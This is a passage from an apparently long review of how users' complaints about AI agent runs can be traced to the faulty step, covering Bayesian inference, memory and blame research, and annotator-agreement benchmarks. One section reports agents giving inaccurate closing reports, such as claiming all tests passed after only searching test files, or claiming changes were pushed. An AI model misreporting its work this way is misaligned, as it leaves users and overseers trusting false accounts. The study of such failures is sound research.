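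To learn from a message, their program extracts a sentiment score ζ and a list **f** of the features that the message concerns. It then assumes that

ζ ≈ **f** · **w**,

where **w** contains the value that the teacher secretly places on each feature, and adjusts its estimate of **w** to fit. The three kinds of feedback differ only in **f**. For "I think Yellow is bad", **f** contains yellow and nothing else. For "Not a good move", it contains every feature of every object that the learner picked up, in proportion to how often it occurred. A learner who took four pink squares and one yellow circle would lower its opinion of pink squares most, even if the circle had spoiled the round.

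That is the credit assignment problem again, and it was mild in the game because a learner had time to collect at most five objects in a round. In a run of 48 steps, "this is wrong" applies to everything. "It went wrong after the search" is also evaluative, but mentioning the search narrows down which behaviour is being judged. An imperative complaint points to the step where the agent could have taken the other action, which is step 12 here. With a descriptive complaint about last year's numbers, a program can look for matches in the record, and it would find both the 2024 file and the December 2024 dates.

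People also convey information by what they leave out. Sumers and colleagues built one version of their program that took messages literally and another that also assumed that a message without a clear sentiment is praise and that features nobody mentions don't matter. With new human teachers, the literal version earned 34.7% of the highest possible score, and the version with the added assumptions earned 42.8%. Human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores, earned 44.3%.

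Neither assumption is safe for complaints. A user who reports a fault and writes only "the search" is not praising it, and a step the user doesn't mention may be one they never saw. The researchers also trained a small neural network on the messages. Its training data contained few negative descriptions, so it misread them, and a complaint such as "These are last year's numbers" is a negative description.

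### Working backwards from the words to the step

A listener who hears "it went wrong after the search" can ask, for each step, how likely this person would be to say this if that step were at fault. Bayes' rule turns the answers into probabilities. For a step *s* and a complaint *c*,

P(s | c) ∝ P(s) × P(c | s).

P(s) is the prior, the probability that step s is at fault before anyone hears the complaint. P(c | s) is the likelihood, the probability of hearing complaint c if step s is at fault. Dividing each step's product, P(s) × P(c | s), by the sum of the products for all steps makes the probabilities add up to one.

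Suppose steps 12, 23, 26 and 40 are the only candidates, each with a prior of 0.25, and the user watched the run. Each fault also has a likelihood, the chance that the user would say "after the search" if that fault had occurred, and the values here are invented. The likelihood is 0.6 for the wrong file, since the phrase would be a natural way to describe that fault. It is 0.4 for a bad conversion, which would come directly after the exchange-rate search, but the user might well mention the conversion instead. It is 0.2 for the overlooked dates and 0.05 for the table, which has nothing to do with either search. Multiplying each likelihood by the prior gives 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.0125, which sum to 0.3125, so step 12 has a probability of 0.15/0.3125 = 0.48.

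A user who saw only the final report may know that agents usually search first and work afterwards, and so may say "after the search" whichever step was at fault. If the likelihood of that complaint is 0.3 for all four steps, it leaves each step's probability of being at fault unchanged. A developer who thinks the user is equally likely to have watched the run or seen only the report should average the two likelihoods for each step, which gives 0.45, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.175.

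| Step | Likelihood if the user watched | Probability if the user watched | Probability if the user saw only the report | Probability if either is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 23 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 26 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Choosing among four equally likely steps takes 2 bits of information. The complaint supplies about 0.36 bits if the user watched the run, none if the user saw only the report, and about 0.08 if the developer can't tell which. Step 12 is the most likely step in two of these three cases, but its probability never exceeds 50%.

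Evidence from the record can change these numbers more than the complaint does. If a check shows that the arithmetic at step 23 is correct, that step's prior falls to zero, and the probabilities for a user who watched become 0.71 for step 12, 0.24 for step 26 and 0.06 for step 40. Using both sources helps here because the complaint makes the table unlikely and the check rules out the conversion.

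The 0.48 measures uncertainty about which step is at fault, so it can't be compared with step 12's responsibility share of 0.625. The calculation also assumes that only one of the four steps is at fault, although steps 12 and 26 both contributed to the failure. A more careful version would include "12 and 26 together" as a candidate.

The likelihoods are hard to estimate. A developer would need many complaints about runs whose faults are already known, and would have to allow for what users misremember. A likelihood that is right for an engineer who reads every step may be badly wrong for a manager who opens the finished report. When the probabilities stay close together, it may be easier to ask the user which search they meant.

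### Complaints as noisy choices

A formula for the likelihoods would avoid having to invent them one by one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general one. They treat every piece of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, in which people usually but not always pick the option that is best by their own standards. If option *c* corresponds to the behaviour ψ(c), and r is the reward that the person places on behaviour, then

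P(c) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over all the options. The number β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes almost certain.

The paper applies this to demonstrations, corrections, switching a robot off and several other kinds of feedback. In one hypothetical example, called "credit assignment", a person looks at a recorded run and picks the segment with the highest reward from all the segments of a fixed length. A person making a complaint would pick the segment with the lowest reward, so the sign of the reward changes.

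For the sales run, let each segment be one step and its badness be the drop in the chance of success from the previous section: 0.50 at step 12, 0.25 at step 26, 0.05 at step 40 and zero at the other 45. With β = 4, a user would pick step 12 only 13% of the time, because most of the choices would fall on the 45 harmless steps. With β = 10, the user would pick it 72% of the time. The same user and run can therefore produce a rather useless complaint or a good one depending on β, which nobody has measured for complaints about agents.

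The model also assumes that the developer knows which options the person chose from. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that this is risky when nobody shows the person the options, since a wrong guess about them leads to wrong conclusions about the reward. Suppose the user checked the run only at steps 26, 40 and 48. With β = 10, that user would pick step 26 about 82% of the time and could not pick step 12. A program that assumed the user chose among all 48 steps would treat the complaint as good evidence that step 12 was not at fault.

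A more basic problem is that the user has to know how bad each segment was. In Shen and colleagues' study, the marks that people and models made seldom fell where the agent's chance of success dropped. Changing β cannot fix that, because β only sets how random the user's choices are, and a user who always blames the step where the trouble became visible is making a consistent error. The paper itself warns that a robot with a wrong model of the person may do more harm by adapting its reward than by leaving it alone.

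Two of the paper's other ideas seem more useful for complaints. The first is that people reward or punish a robot relative to what they expected, so punishment is better read as a preference for the expected behaviour than as a low score. "Went wrong" likewise compares the run with one the user had in mind, so a developer who knows what the user expected knows more than the words convey. The second is that the choice of feedback is also informative. A user who wrote "after the search" when they could have written "you opened the wrong file" probably didn't know about the file.

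### Finding a described moment in a video

Finding the part of a run that a complaint refers to is similar to finding a moment in a video from a description, which researchers have studied for years. They usually score predictions by intersection over union, which is the time that the predicted and true intervals share, divided by the time that at least one of them covers. Scores range from 0, when the prediction misses the moment entirely, to 1, when it matches exactly.

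Hendricks, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Localizing Moments in Video with Temporal Language*, collected sentences with "before", "after", "then" and "while" for a dataset called TEMPO. An example is "the little girl talks after bending down", where "bending down" is the landmark. The videos lasted 25 to 30 seconds and were divided into five-second pieces, so a 30-second video had only 21 possible answers. The best model's first choice was right for 14.43% of the "after" sentences, rising to 36.48% when the researchers told it where the landmark was. For "before", the figures were 32.33% and 52.58%, but guessing from the usual position of the answer already scored 29.31%, close to the first figure. The model is long out of date, but its results still show that much of the difficulty lay in finding the landmark, and much of the rest in working out how the answer related to it.

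Current models handle short clips far better, but they still struggle with long videos. In *Natural-Language Temporal Grounding in Hour-Long Videos is a Search Problem* (Seo and Kim, 2026), the videos average 76 minutes and the typical event lasts nine seconds. The open model Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.579 on short clips and 0.110 on these videos, and Gemini-3.5-flash fell from 0.466 to 0.115. CLIP, a much simpler model that compares each frame with the description separately, fell only from 0.332 to 0.269, so it beat both on the long videos.

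The large models could still recognise the events. When Seo and Kim cut the video down to 30 seconds around the right moment, Qwen scored 0.572, about as well as on short clips. In 85 of 100 sampled failures, its answer was more than five minutes away from the event. Seo and Kim then used CLIP to pick three likely places and had Qwen examine only about six minutes of video around them. Qwen scored 0.354 this way, 6.7 times its score on the whole video with the standard number of frames and about three times its best score with more frames.

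Training also helps. In *TimeLens2*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to search full-length videos, which raised its average score over seven benchmarks by 18.1 points to 48.0 out of 100. They let an answer contain several separate intervals, since the same event may occur more than once. Intersection over union gives zero to both a near miss and a wild guess, so they added a reward that shrinks as the distance between the predicted and true intervals grows.

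Exact-step accuracy has the same defect. If the distance reward were applied to single steps, with step 12 as the reference, it would give step 13 about 0.37 and step 40 almost nothing. That would help a program learning to search, but closeness in a log is a poor guide to blame. Step 13 would score higher than step 26, even though step 26 contributed to the failure of the sales report and step 13 did not.

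Models also have trouble with the order of events. *Burn After Reading* (2025) found that a model may match every event in a series of pictures to the right picture and still not grasp the order. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations*, tested Qwen3-VL-8B on short clips. It could tell events that occurred from events that didn't in over 90% of cases. When asked which of two events came first, it was right 64% of the time, but when it scored a true and a reversed description separately, it gave the true one the higher score only 52% of the time, barely above chance. Comparison also helped with three events. Scoring all six possible orders and subtracting the best rival's score improved how well the model separated true and false descriptions, from 71.7 to 81.4 on a scale where 50 is chance.

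### What carries over to agent logs

The results on long videos suggest finding the landmark first and then reading the steps around it closely, instead of giving a model the whole log and asking for a step number. They also suggest keeping both searches as possible landmarks. Choi and colleagues' results suggest showing a model the rival readings of a complaint side by side, because it may accept each one when given it alone.

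Logs lack much of what makes video hard. Each tool call has a name and a step number, so a program can list every search and find what came after it without a model's help. Video researchers have had to add something similar to step numbers. *VTimeCoT* (2025) raised GPT-4o's score on one benchmark from 41.85 to 49.40 by drawing a progress bar on the frames. Logs lose some of their advantage when several agents work at once, because the agents' steps overlap. Choi and colleagues also found overlapping actions the hardest case. When one action took place during another, their untrained model preferred a false "before" or "after" to a true "while" more often than not.

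In other respects, a complaint is harder to match to a moment than a video query. Seo and Kim removed repeated events, wrote questions that matched only one moment, and dropped 102 that remained ambiguous. Users' complaints aren't screened this way, and a log may contain two searches, or dozens in a run of 150 steps. The person who writes a video query has usually seen the moment and describes what is visible in it, but "it went wrong" describes nothing visible. Interpreting "after the search" correctly would give a program a place to start reading, but not the kind of mistake to look for.

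## What people remember of a sequence and which event they blame

People who complain about a run are usually working from memory, and often they have no memory of the run itself. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who oversaw their agents mostly through spot checks, and a study of four software engineers whose attention declined as the task went on. Both groups were small and made up of professionals. A manager who asked for a sales report may look only at the agent's closing message.

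### What the closing report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of a run its final message covers, using 5,851 coding sessions from real developers with 355,942 tool calls. They used a language model to extract the claims from each final message, then matched each claim to at most one action in the log. On average, the messages mentioned 9.4% of the actions. In a second test, a model was given only the final message and listed the types of action it implied. These lists had a mean F1 score of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 combines the share of listed actions that were correct with the share of real actions that were listed.

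Both figures mostly reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, which could match at most 7% of the actions. Even a report that listed four actions correctly would have an F1 of only about 0.13. So the figures aren't evidence that agents hide their work, but someone who reads only the report learns nothing about most of the steps. A sparse report isn't a sign of trouble either, since reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

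About a third of the claims concerned results rather than actions, and some had nothing in the log to support them. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched through the test files. Another reported sending its changes to a shared repository, but the log ended with a status check. It is unclear how common unsupported claims are, because the model that checked the claims agreed poorly with a human coder and was far more lenient.

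The reports also tend to resemble the agent's plan when the agent departs from it. Agents that stated a plan abandoned 28% of its steps on average. When they followed the plan exactly, the order of actions in the report tended to match the log. The further they departed from it, the more the report resembled the plan instead (a correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions). Controlling for the lengths of the plan, log and report hardly changed this. The comparison used only six broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it can't show whether reports name the wrong files.

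Suppose the agent in the sales run planned to find the 2025 sales file, look up exchange rates, convert the figures and write the table. Its closing report might well repeat that list, including the words "2025 sales file". A user who read only that report and placed the error after the search would be trusting the agent's own account.

### Remembering which came first

A user who watched the run has to remember the order of its events. According to Zacks and colleagues' event segmentation theory, people divide continuous activity into separate events. *Effects of cues to event segmentation on subsequent memory* explains that people keep a mental model of the current event, use it to predict what comes next, and monitor how accurate the predictions are. When the predictions start to fail, they begin a new event. In the sales run, a user might begin a new event when the agent stops looking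 for files and starts reading one, and another when it turns to exchange rates.

These boundaries affect memory for order. In a typical experiment, people see a series of pictures or scenes and later say which of two came first. DuBrow and Davachi reported in 2013 that people do worse when a boundary separates the two, and *Distinct neural mechanisms for remembering when an event occurred* cites this result alongside similar findings. In a later study, *Coarser event segmentation and impaired temporal order memory in subclinical ADHD*, 70 participants were right about 86% of pairs from the same scene and 71% of pairs from different scenes. Across four experiments, Pu, Kong and colleagues (2022) found that boundaries improve memory for order within an event and impair it between events (*Event boundaries shape temporal organization of memory by resetting temporal context*).

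Other replications had more mixed results. In *Shared and distinct cognitive processes across multiple virtual navigation tasks*, 24 participants showed no reliable effect when the boundaries were changes of sound, but did show one for scenes from a film. In an experiment in *Time changes*, people took longer to judge order across a boundary but were no less accurate. The effect seems real, but its size depends a good deal on the material.

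An effect as large as the one found for scenes would make complaints much less informative. Suppose a user who means the exchange-rate search places the trouble on the correct side of it 71% of the time, and that each of the 48 steps is equally likely to be at fault. Hearing "after" then raises the probability that the fault is in steps 23 to 48 from 54% to 74%. With perfect memory, it would rise to 100%. The memory errors reduce the information in the remark from about 0.88 bits to 0.12.

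Memory for a real run could be better than this, because the steps have a logical order. An agent must open a file before it can convert the figures in it, so a user can work out that part of the sequence without remembering it. But people's ideas about causes can also distort the order they remember. In *Time Reordered*, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado showed people a short animation of three objects in which one started moving before the object that seemed to push it. Viewers reported the order that made causal sense. They also failed to recognise the clip they had seen, preferring one in which the cause came first. They had seen the animation only moments earlier, so this is weak evidence about a run that lasts minutes. If something similar happens, a user who blames the exchange-rate search for the wrong totals could remember the agent opening the sales file after that search, even if the agent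 opened it before.

In *Pupil-linked arousal signals track the temporal organization of events in memory*, people also remembered two items as further apart in time when a boundary had come between them, although the real distance was the same. They were worse at remembering which item in these pairs came first, even with four other items in between. In the sales run, a user might therefore not describe step 12 as "right after" the file search if opening the file felt like the start of a new stage.

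Dividing the agent's log into labelled stages might help users remember it, but the evidence is unclear on how many stages to use. Pu and colleagues found that shorter events improved memory for order, though only for items near the start of an event. In *From a Lived Event to Its Autobiographical Memory*, which used wearable cameras to study memory for a real event, healthy participants who divided the event into fewer, larger parts were better at putting it in order.

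### Complaints that arrive late

People often wait before they report a problem. Castillo and Hartson's *Trusting Remote Users… Can They Identify Problems Without Involving Usability Experts?* describes an experiment, first published in 1998, in which 24 students looked up films in the Internet Movie Database. After a short training session, the students worked alone and clicked a button to report any difficulty. The experimenters reviewed the video recordings and found 97 incidents, of which the students had reported 66. Most of the unreported incidents were minor. The students also judged severity well, agreeing with the experimenters on 83% of the incidents both had identified.

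People were much slower to report problems than the experimenters had expected. They were told to report each problem immediately, but 70% of the reports came after the task was over. The average delay ranged from 24 seconds for minor problems to four and a half minutes for severe ones, perhaps because people wanted to understand a serious problem, or get past it, before describing it.

Castillo and Hartson had planned for the button to save the previous two minutes of screen video, but because of the delay, most of those clips would have missed the problem. They redesigned the tool so that users could choose when to record and re-enact what had happened. A program that matches complaints only to the agent's latest steps would fail in the same way on a larger scale. An agent that takes ten actions in 45 seconds, very roughly the pace of a Claude Code exchange, would take 60 in four and a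 half minutes, more than in the whole sales run.

The students also sent eight reports of problems that the experimenters couldn't see on the recordings. Castillo and Hartson concluded that these problems were real. Similarly, a developer shouldn't dismiss a complaint just because nothing in the log matches it.

A replay can make late reports more reliable. In stimulated retrospective think-aloud, a person completes a task in silence, then describes it with a recording as a reminder. Guan, Lee and Cuddihy (2006) compared such accounts with participants' eye movements during the task. They found that the accounts were a valid record of what people had attended to, with a low risk that people had made things up, and were no less valid for complex tasks. Castillo and Hartson cite a 1993 study in which users who watched a video of their own work could say when they had encountered an error.

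These results are encouraging for a developer who can show the run to the user again, but they aren't evidence that a remark made from memory is reliable. Eye movements also don't indicate whether people are right about causes.

### The first event or the last

Even a user who remembers the whole run has to choose which event to blame. Psychologists have found that people often pick the first event when each one leads to the next, but tend to pick the last when the events are independent.

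Wells, Taylor and Turtle (1987) reported the preference for the first event. In their story, someone hurries across town to a stereo sale and is delayed by a speeding ticket, a flat tyre, a traffic jam and a group of elderly people crossing the road. The last stereo sells a few minutes before the person arrives. *Counterfactual Reasoning Deficits in Schizophrenia Patients* (Contreras, Albacete and colleagues, 2016) used the same story but varied the order of the mishaps. Of its 40 healthy participants, 60% chose to undo whichever mishap came first. But *Counterfactual Reasoning in Non-psychotic First-Degree Relatives of People with Schizophrenia* (Albacete, Contreras and colleagues, 2016) used the story with 44 healthy participants, and only 29.5% chose the first mishap, close to the 25% that guessing would produce.

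The story itself may be part of the trouble, because a reader could reasonably see it as either a causal chain or a series of independent events. Researchers usually cite it as evidence about causal chains, but Contreras and colleagues describe the four mishaps as independent, since a speeding ticket, for example, doesn't cause a flat tyre.

The preference for the last event has held up better, at least in games. In Miller and Gunasegaram's 1990 scenario, two players, Jones and Cooper, each win £1,000 if their coins match. Jones tosses a head, then Cooper tosses a tail, and most people say the result would have been different if only Cooper had tossed a head. They also expect Cooper to feel more guilt and receive more blame, although the two tosses contributed equally. Two bachelor's theses repeated the experiment with preregistered plans. Killingberg (2023) reproduced the effect with 211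 people, and again with 664 people in a study of longer sequences. Nordbø (2023), in *Revisiting Temporality Effect*, also reproduced it, both for the event people would undo and for guilt and blame, but found that it disappeared or reversed in a version involving choice.

The effect is weaker in everyday stories. Segura and McCloy (2003), in *Counterfactual thinking in everyday life situations*, told 132 students about Maria, who does some chores, drives off and has an accident. They then asked what Maria might wish she had not done. When the story listed nine activities, 26% chose the last, more than chose any other. When it listed three, 29% chose the last, which was not reliably more than the share who chose the first or second.

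People may also imagine changing one event but blame another. Walsh and Byrne (2004), in *Counterfactual Thinking*, described a game in which two players had to pick cards of different colours but both picked black. When the rule was that the players would win if one of them, but not both, picked a red card, 40% of participants imagined changing the first player's card and 24% the second's. Yet 70% expected the second player to feel more guilt, and 10% the first. A user might therefore name one step when asked "what should have gone differently?" and another when asked "what was to blame?"

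### Two explanations, two predictions

*Crediting Causality* (Spellman, 1997) explains both tendencies by proposing that people judge each event by how much it changed the probability of the outcome, given what had already happened. These changes resemble the drops in prefix value. Jones's toss leaves the players' chance of winning at 50%, and Cooper's takes it to zero, so Cooper gets the blame. In a row of falling dominoes, the first tile makes the rest almost certain to fall, so people blame whoever pushed it. With the figures used for the sales run, step 12 lowers the chance of success by 0.50 and step 26 by 0.25, so the theory predicts that a user who knew this would blame step 12.

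Quillien, O'Neill and Henne, in *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios*, offer a different account. People imagine many versions of what happened, changing recent events more readily than early ones, and treat an event as a cause to the extent that it goes together with the outcome across those versions. Each version keeps event *t* as it was with probability s_t and otherwise draws it again, in which case it occurs with its usual probability p. The event therefore occurs in the imagined versions with probability

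q_t = s_t + (1 − s_t) · p,

and its causal strength is the correlation between the event and the outcome. The researchers fitted the model to people's judgments of stories with three events. The estimated probability of leaving an event unchanged was 0.92 for the first, 0.71 for the second and 0.17 for the third.

Applied to the sales run, this model reverses the prediction. Suppose the user knows that the report failed because the agent both chose the wrong file (event 1) and ignored the dates (event 2), and treats the two as independent. Then

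strength of 1 = √[q₂(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₁q₂)] and strength of 2 = √[q₁(1 − q₂) / (1 − q₁q₂)].

With p set at 0.5 for both events, the first two estimates give q₁ = 0.96 and q₂ = 0.855. The wrong file then has a strength of 0.44, and the ignored dates have a strength of 0.88. The user would mainly blame step 26, simply because it is easier to imagine the agent noticing the dates than starting the run differently.

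If either of two faults alone would have spoiled the report, such as the wrong file at step 12 and the wrong exchange rates at step 23, the same numbers give 0.37 for the earlier fault and 0.19 for the later one. This fits *Counterfactual thinking and recency effects in causal judgment* (2021), which reports that people usually credit a basketball team's win to its last basket rather than its first, but do the opposite when the outcome has more causes than it needed.

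The experiments don't clearly favour one theory. Walsh and Byrne changed only the wording of the rule, not the odds, so Spellman's theory can't explain why people then imagined a different card. The theory does fit their finding that guilt stayed with the second player. Nordbø concluded that the results of the thesis favour the counterfactual account, but Killingberg found that changing the odds of winning changed people's preference for the last event.

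### Events that look out of place

When people decide which event to blame, its timing competes with whether it seems abnormal or breaks a rule. Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014), in *The good, the bad, and the timely*, describe an earlier experiment in which an administrative assistant and a professor each take one of the last two pens from a receptionist's desk. The rules allow assistants, but not professors, to take pens, and people mostly hold the professor responsible for the shortage.

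In an experiment with more than 2,000 participants, Reuter and colleagues tested how timing and rule-breaking together affect whom people name as the cause. Alice and Zoe both log in to a central computer and unknowingly trigger a fault that occurs whenever two people are logged in. If they log in at the same time, 81.5% of people say that both caused the result. If Zoe logs in half an hour after Alice, 42.5% still say both, but 40% name Zoe alone. This preference for naming Zoe almost disappears if Alice broke a company rule by logging in, even though the rule has nothing to do with the fault.

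Segura and McCloy found something similar in a second experiment, where one of Maria's activities was reading a magazine and the other eight were household tasks. Overall, 30% of participants chose to undo the magazine reading, and no more than 9% chose any one household task. The position of the magazine reading still mattered, since 40% chose it when it came last and 31% when it came first.

If users of agents judge in the same way, they will overlook mistakes that look like normal work. Agents normally open a file after a file search, so step 12 would not stand out to someone watching. In Shen and colleagues' coding runs, too, the agent was usually only reading something at the step where its chance of success fell most. An error message or a strange detour stands out far more, even if it did no harm.

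What seems abnormal also depends on how things turned out. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. People who estimate the chance of an event tend to remember giving a higher figure if they later believe the event happened. Contreras and colleagues note that imagining how things might have gone otherwise can increase the distortion, and people usually do some of this when they complain. A user who thought the December dates were a harmless detail at the time may later remember having been suspicious. Only a complaint made before the result appeared avoids this bias, and Castillo and Hartson's students seldom complained that early about anything serious.

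### Who would blame which step

None of these experiments tested people's memory of an agent's run. Their participants mostly judged pictures, film scenes and very short stories, so any prediction about the sales report is an extrapolation:

| What the user knows | Likely target of the complaint |
|---|---|
| Only the closing report | A stage that the report mentions, or the report itself |
| The run, but not how its steps depend on one another | Step 26, which was late and odd, or a later step |
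| The run, and that the totals came from the file opened at step 12 | Step 12 or step 26, depending on which theory is right |

The second and third rows differ in how the user sees the run. A user who knows that every later figure came from one file sees a chain of causes, and *Infants' Perception of Causal Chains* found that both adults and 15-month-old infants treat the first action in such a chain as the main cause. If the user sees 48 separate actions instead, the run is more like Maria's morning, and the choice of step is likely to be scattered, with some preference for the end.

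A developer could test these predictions by planting a fault at a known step. Some people would watch the run, and others would read only the final report. A day later, everyone would say what went wrong and when. Likelihoods estimated from their answers would replace the invented ones in the Bayesian calculation.

Until then, a complaint about an early, ordinary-looking step probably deserves more weight than one about a late, conspicuous step. Users might name step 26 even if the fault was at step 12, but they would have little reason to name step 12 unless they had seen what the agent did with the file.

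## How well people find the error with the record in front of them

People who read the same full log often blame different steps, even though they don't have to remember the order of events or trust the agent's closing report. In the sales run, for example, they can look up the file name at step 12 and the December dates at step 26.

### Pairs of annotators on long runs

LongRCA Bench, whose runs average 156 steps, shows how often people find the error with the record in front of them. Zhang and colleagues built it from failed attempts at five existing benchmarks and planted no errors. About 60% of the runs are travel-planning tasks.

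Twenty-two master's and doctoral students in computer science labelled the runs. Each student read the task, the complete log and the benchmark's evaluation of the result, then named the root step and the role at fault, meaning the part of the agent system responsible, such as the planner or the agent that looks for places to stay. The students also gave reasons for their choices. A language model wrote summaries to help them navigate the log, but did not suggest a cause. Labelling one run typically took 30 to 40 minutes.

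The root step, a version of the decisive error, is the earliest step that introduced an error that mattered to the failure and was still unrepaired at the end of the run. Steps that only carry out, pass on or reveal an earlier error don't count. If one agent gives a faulty instruction and another follows it, the instruction is the root. By these rules, the root of the sales run is step 12.

At least two students independently labelled 294 of the runs, which gives 310 pairs of answers. The two students named the same role in 66.1% of pairs but the same step in only 40.3%. Two people choosing at random from 156 steps would agree less than 1% of the time, so the students were clearly responding to something in the logs.

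Counting near misses as agreement raises the agreement rate only a little. The two students' answers were within five steps of each other in 50.3% of pairs and more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. Only 31 of the 185 disagreeing pairs were within five steps, so most of the others had probably picked different events rather than disagreed about where the same mistake began. The median gap was 42 steps when two students blamed different roles, and they chose the same step 59% of the time when they blamed the same role.

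Two experts then settled the disagreements, using the logs and the students' written reasons. They reviewed 1,200 runs and dropped 60 for unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak evidence. Each remaining run has a single reference step, even where the students disagreed widely. The best search program in the main test picked a different step in about three quarters of runs. A program's pick that differs from the reference step may still match one student's choice.

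### Three experts who marked every step

Annotators who can mark as many steps as they like also disagree. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark called MP-Bench, for which three hired specialists with five to more than ten years of experience in AI each read 289 runs. They marked every step that helped cause a failure and gave a reason and the action the agent should have taken. The runs were much shorter than those in LongRCA Bench, averaging 33 steps for one kind of agent system and eight for the other.

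Of the steps that at least one specialist marked, all three marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

The 16.2% looks far worse than the students' 40.3%, but it requires three people to agree, and every extra step that one person marks lowers it. A fairer comparison is how often a second specialist shared the first one's view. Out of 1,000 marked steps, 162 have three marks, 278 have two and 561 have one (the shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding). That makes 1,603 marks. The chance that a particular colleague also marked the same step is therefore

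(3 × 162 + 278) / 1,603 ≈ 0.48.

According to In and colleagues, much of this disagreement is legitimate. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and blames them for starting with code, while another thinks that is acceptable. Both have read the log correctly, but they disagree about how the job should be done.

### Agreement beyond chance

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs labelled by three people who had built and debugged agent systems. Before any discussion, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.64 on the faulty step and 0.72 on the responsible agent or component.

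Alpha measures how far people agree beyond what chance would produce:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e is the disagreement expected if the answers were paired at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Alpha's correction for chance agreement matters most when there are few possible answers. As an invented example, suppose two annotators name different agents in 20% of runs. Most systems have only a few agents, so answers paired at random might differ 71% of the time, and alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.71, or 0.72. Random answers about steps would differ much more often, perhaps 95% of the time. If the annotators named different steps in 34% of runs, alpha would be 1 − 0.34/0.95, or 0.64. They would agree on the exact step in the other 66% of runs, well above the students' 40.3%.

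This calculation treats any two different steps as equally far apart. Another version of alpha squares the distance between the answers, so steps 12 and 13 would count as a disagreement of 1, and steps 12 and 40 as 784. Near misses then hardly lower the score, so annotators could reach 0.64 with far fewer exact matches. Chen and colleagues don't state which version they used or how many runs had more than one annotator, so their result can't be converted into a percentage and compared directly with the others.

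### Why agreement varies

| | LongRCA Bench | MP-Bench | TraceElephant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 156 recorded steps | 33 or 8 steps, depending on the system | 21 or 29 model calls in two of the three systems |
| What annotators look for | The earliest unrepaired error that mattered | Every step that helped cause the failure | The point where failure became inevitable |
| Annotators | 22 students | Three hired specialists | Three people with experience of agent systems |
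| Agreement on the step | 40.3% of pairs | 48% chance that a second specialist marked the same step | Alpha of 0.64 |

Longer runs have more room for mistakes. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) found 841 errors in the 148 runs in *TRAIL*, an average of 5.68 per run, although they had added restrictions to some of the agents' instructions to provoke errors. An annotator who must name one step in such a run has to choose among several errors. But length can't fully explain why annotators disagree, since the MP-Bench specialists disagreed about half the time on runs of modest length.

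Which step counts as the error also depends on the definition. Under Chen and colleagues' rules, an early mistake doesn't count if a later component is responsible for catching it and still could. Suppose a separate checking agent had read the data at step 26 of the sales run and let it pass. The error would then be step 26 in TraceElephant but still step 12 in LongRCA Bench. Annotators could agree perfectly under either rule, so high agreement shows that they apply the rule in the same way, not that the rule picks the most useful step to correct. In and colleagues deliberately gave their specialists no guidance on what a correct run should look like, which probably lowered agreement.

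People don't always follow a written definition. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) asked annotators whether messages between a scientist and a team of agents contained interpretation or judgment. They told the annotators to count any interpretation, but the annotators tended to count only messages that were mostly interpretation. The annotators' agreement was only 0.22 to 0.38 on Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected score.

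Logs sometimes omit information that annotators need. Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of the 184 failures in Who&When. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it was shown, so a reader may be unable to tell whether an agent ignored a fact or never received it. TraceElephant records both what agents wrote and what they were shown. In the sales run, a log that showed only the agent's replies might omit the December dates.

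Help from a model can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. The summaries in LongRCA Bench only described what happened, but they could still have led two students to the same part of a log. Two people who start from the same model-drafted labels, as in Zhao and colleagues' study, may agree because neither changed the draft.

Agreement figures also depend on when researchers measure agreement. All three benchmarks measured it on independent answers. Chen and colleagues' annotators then discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, so agreement on the final labels is complete regardless of how hard the runs were.

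Practice may also help. Before the main work, the LongRCA students labelled 100 runs to improve how they searched the logs and recorded evidence. In that practice round, they chose the same step in only 24.7% of 296 pairs, with a median gap of 17.5 steps. Agreement later rose to 40.3% under the same definition, but the runs were different, so practice may not explain the whole increase. A developer reading one long log for the first time is probably closer to the students in the practice round.

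### Noticing that a result is wrong

The annotators knew that every run had failed, but a user first has to notice the failure. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often don't. It describes three studies of Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent operates a web browser and displays its plan, actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

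In the first study, people supervised three tasks at once. Among the finished attempts, the person and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve calculations of the savings from aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer.

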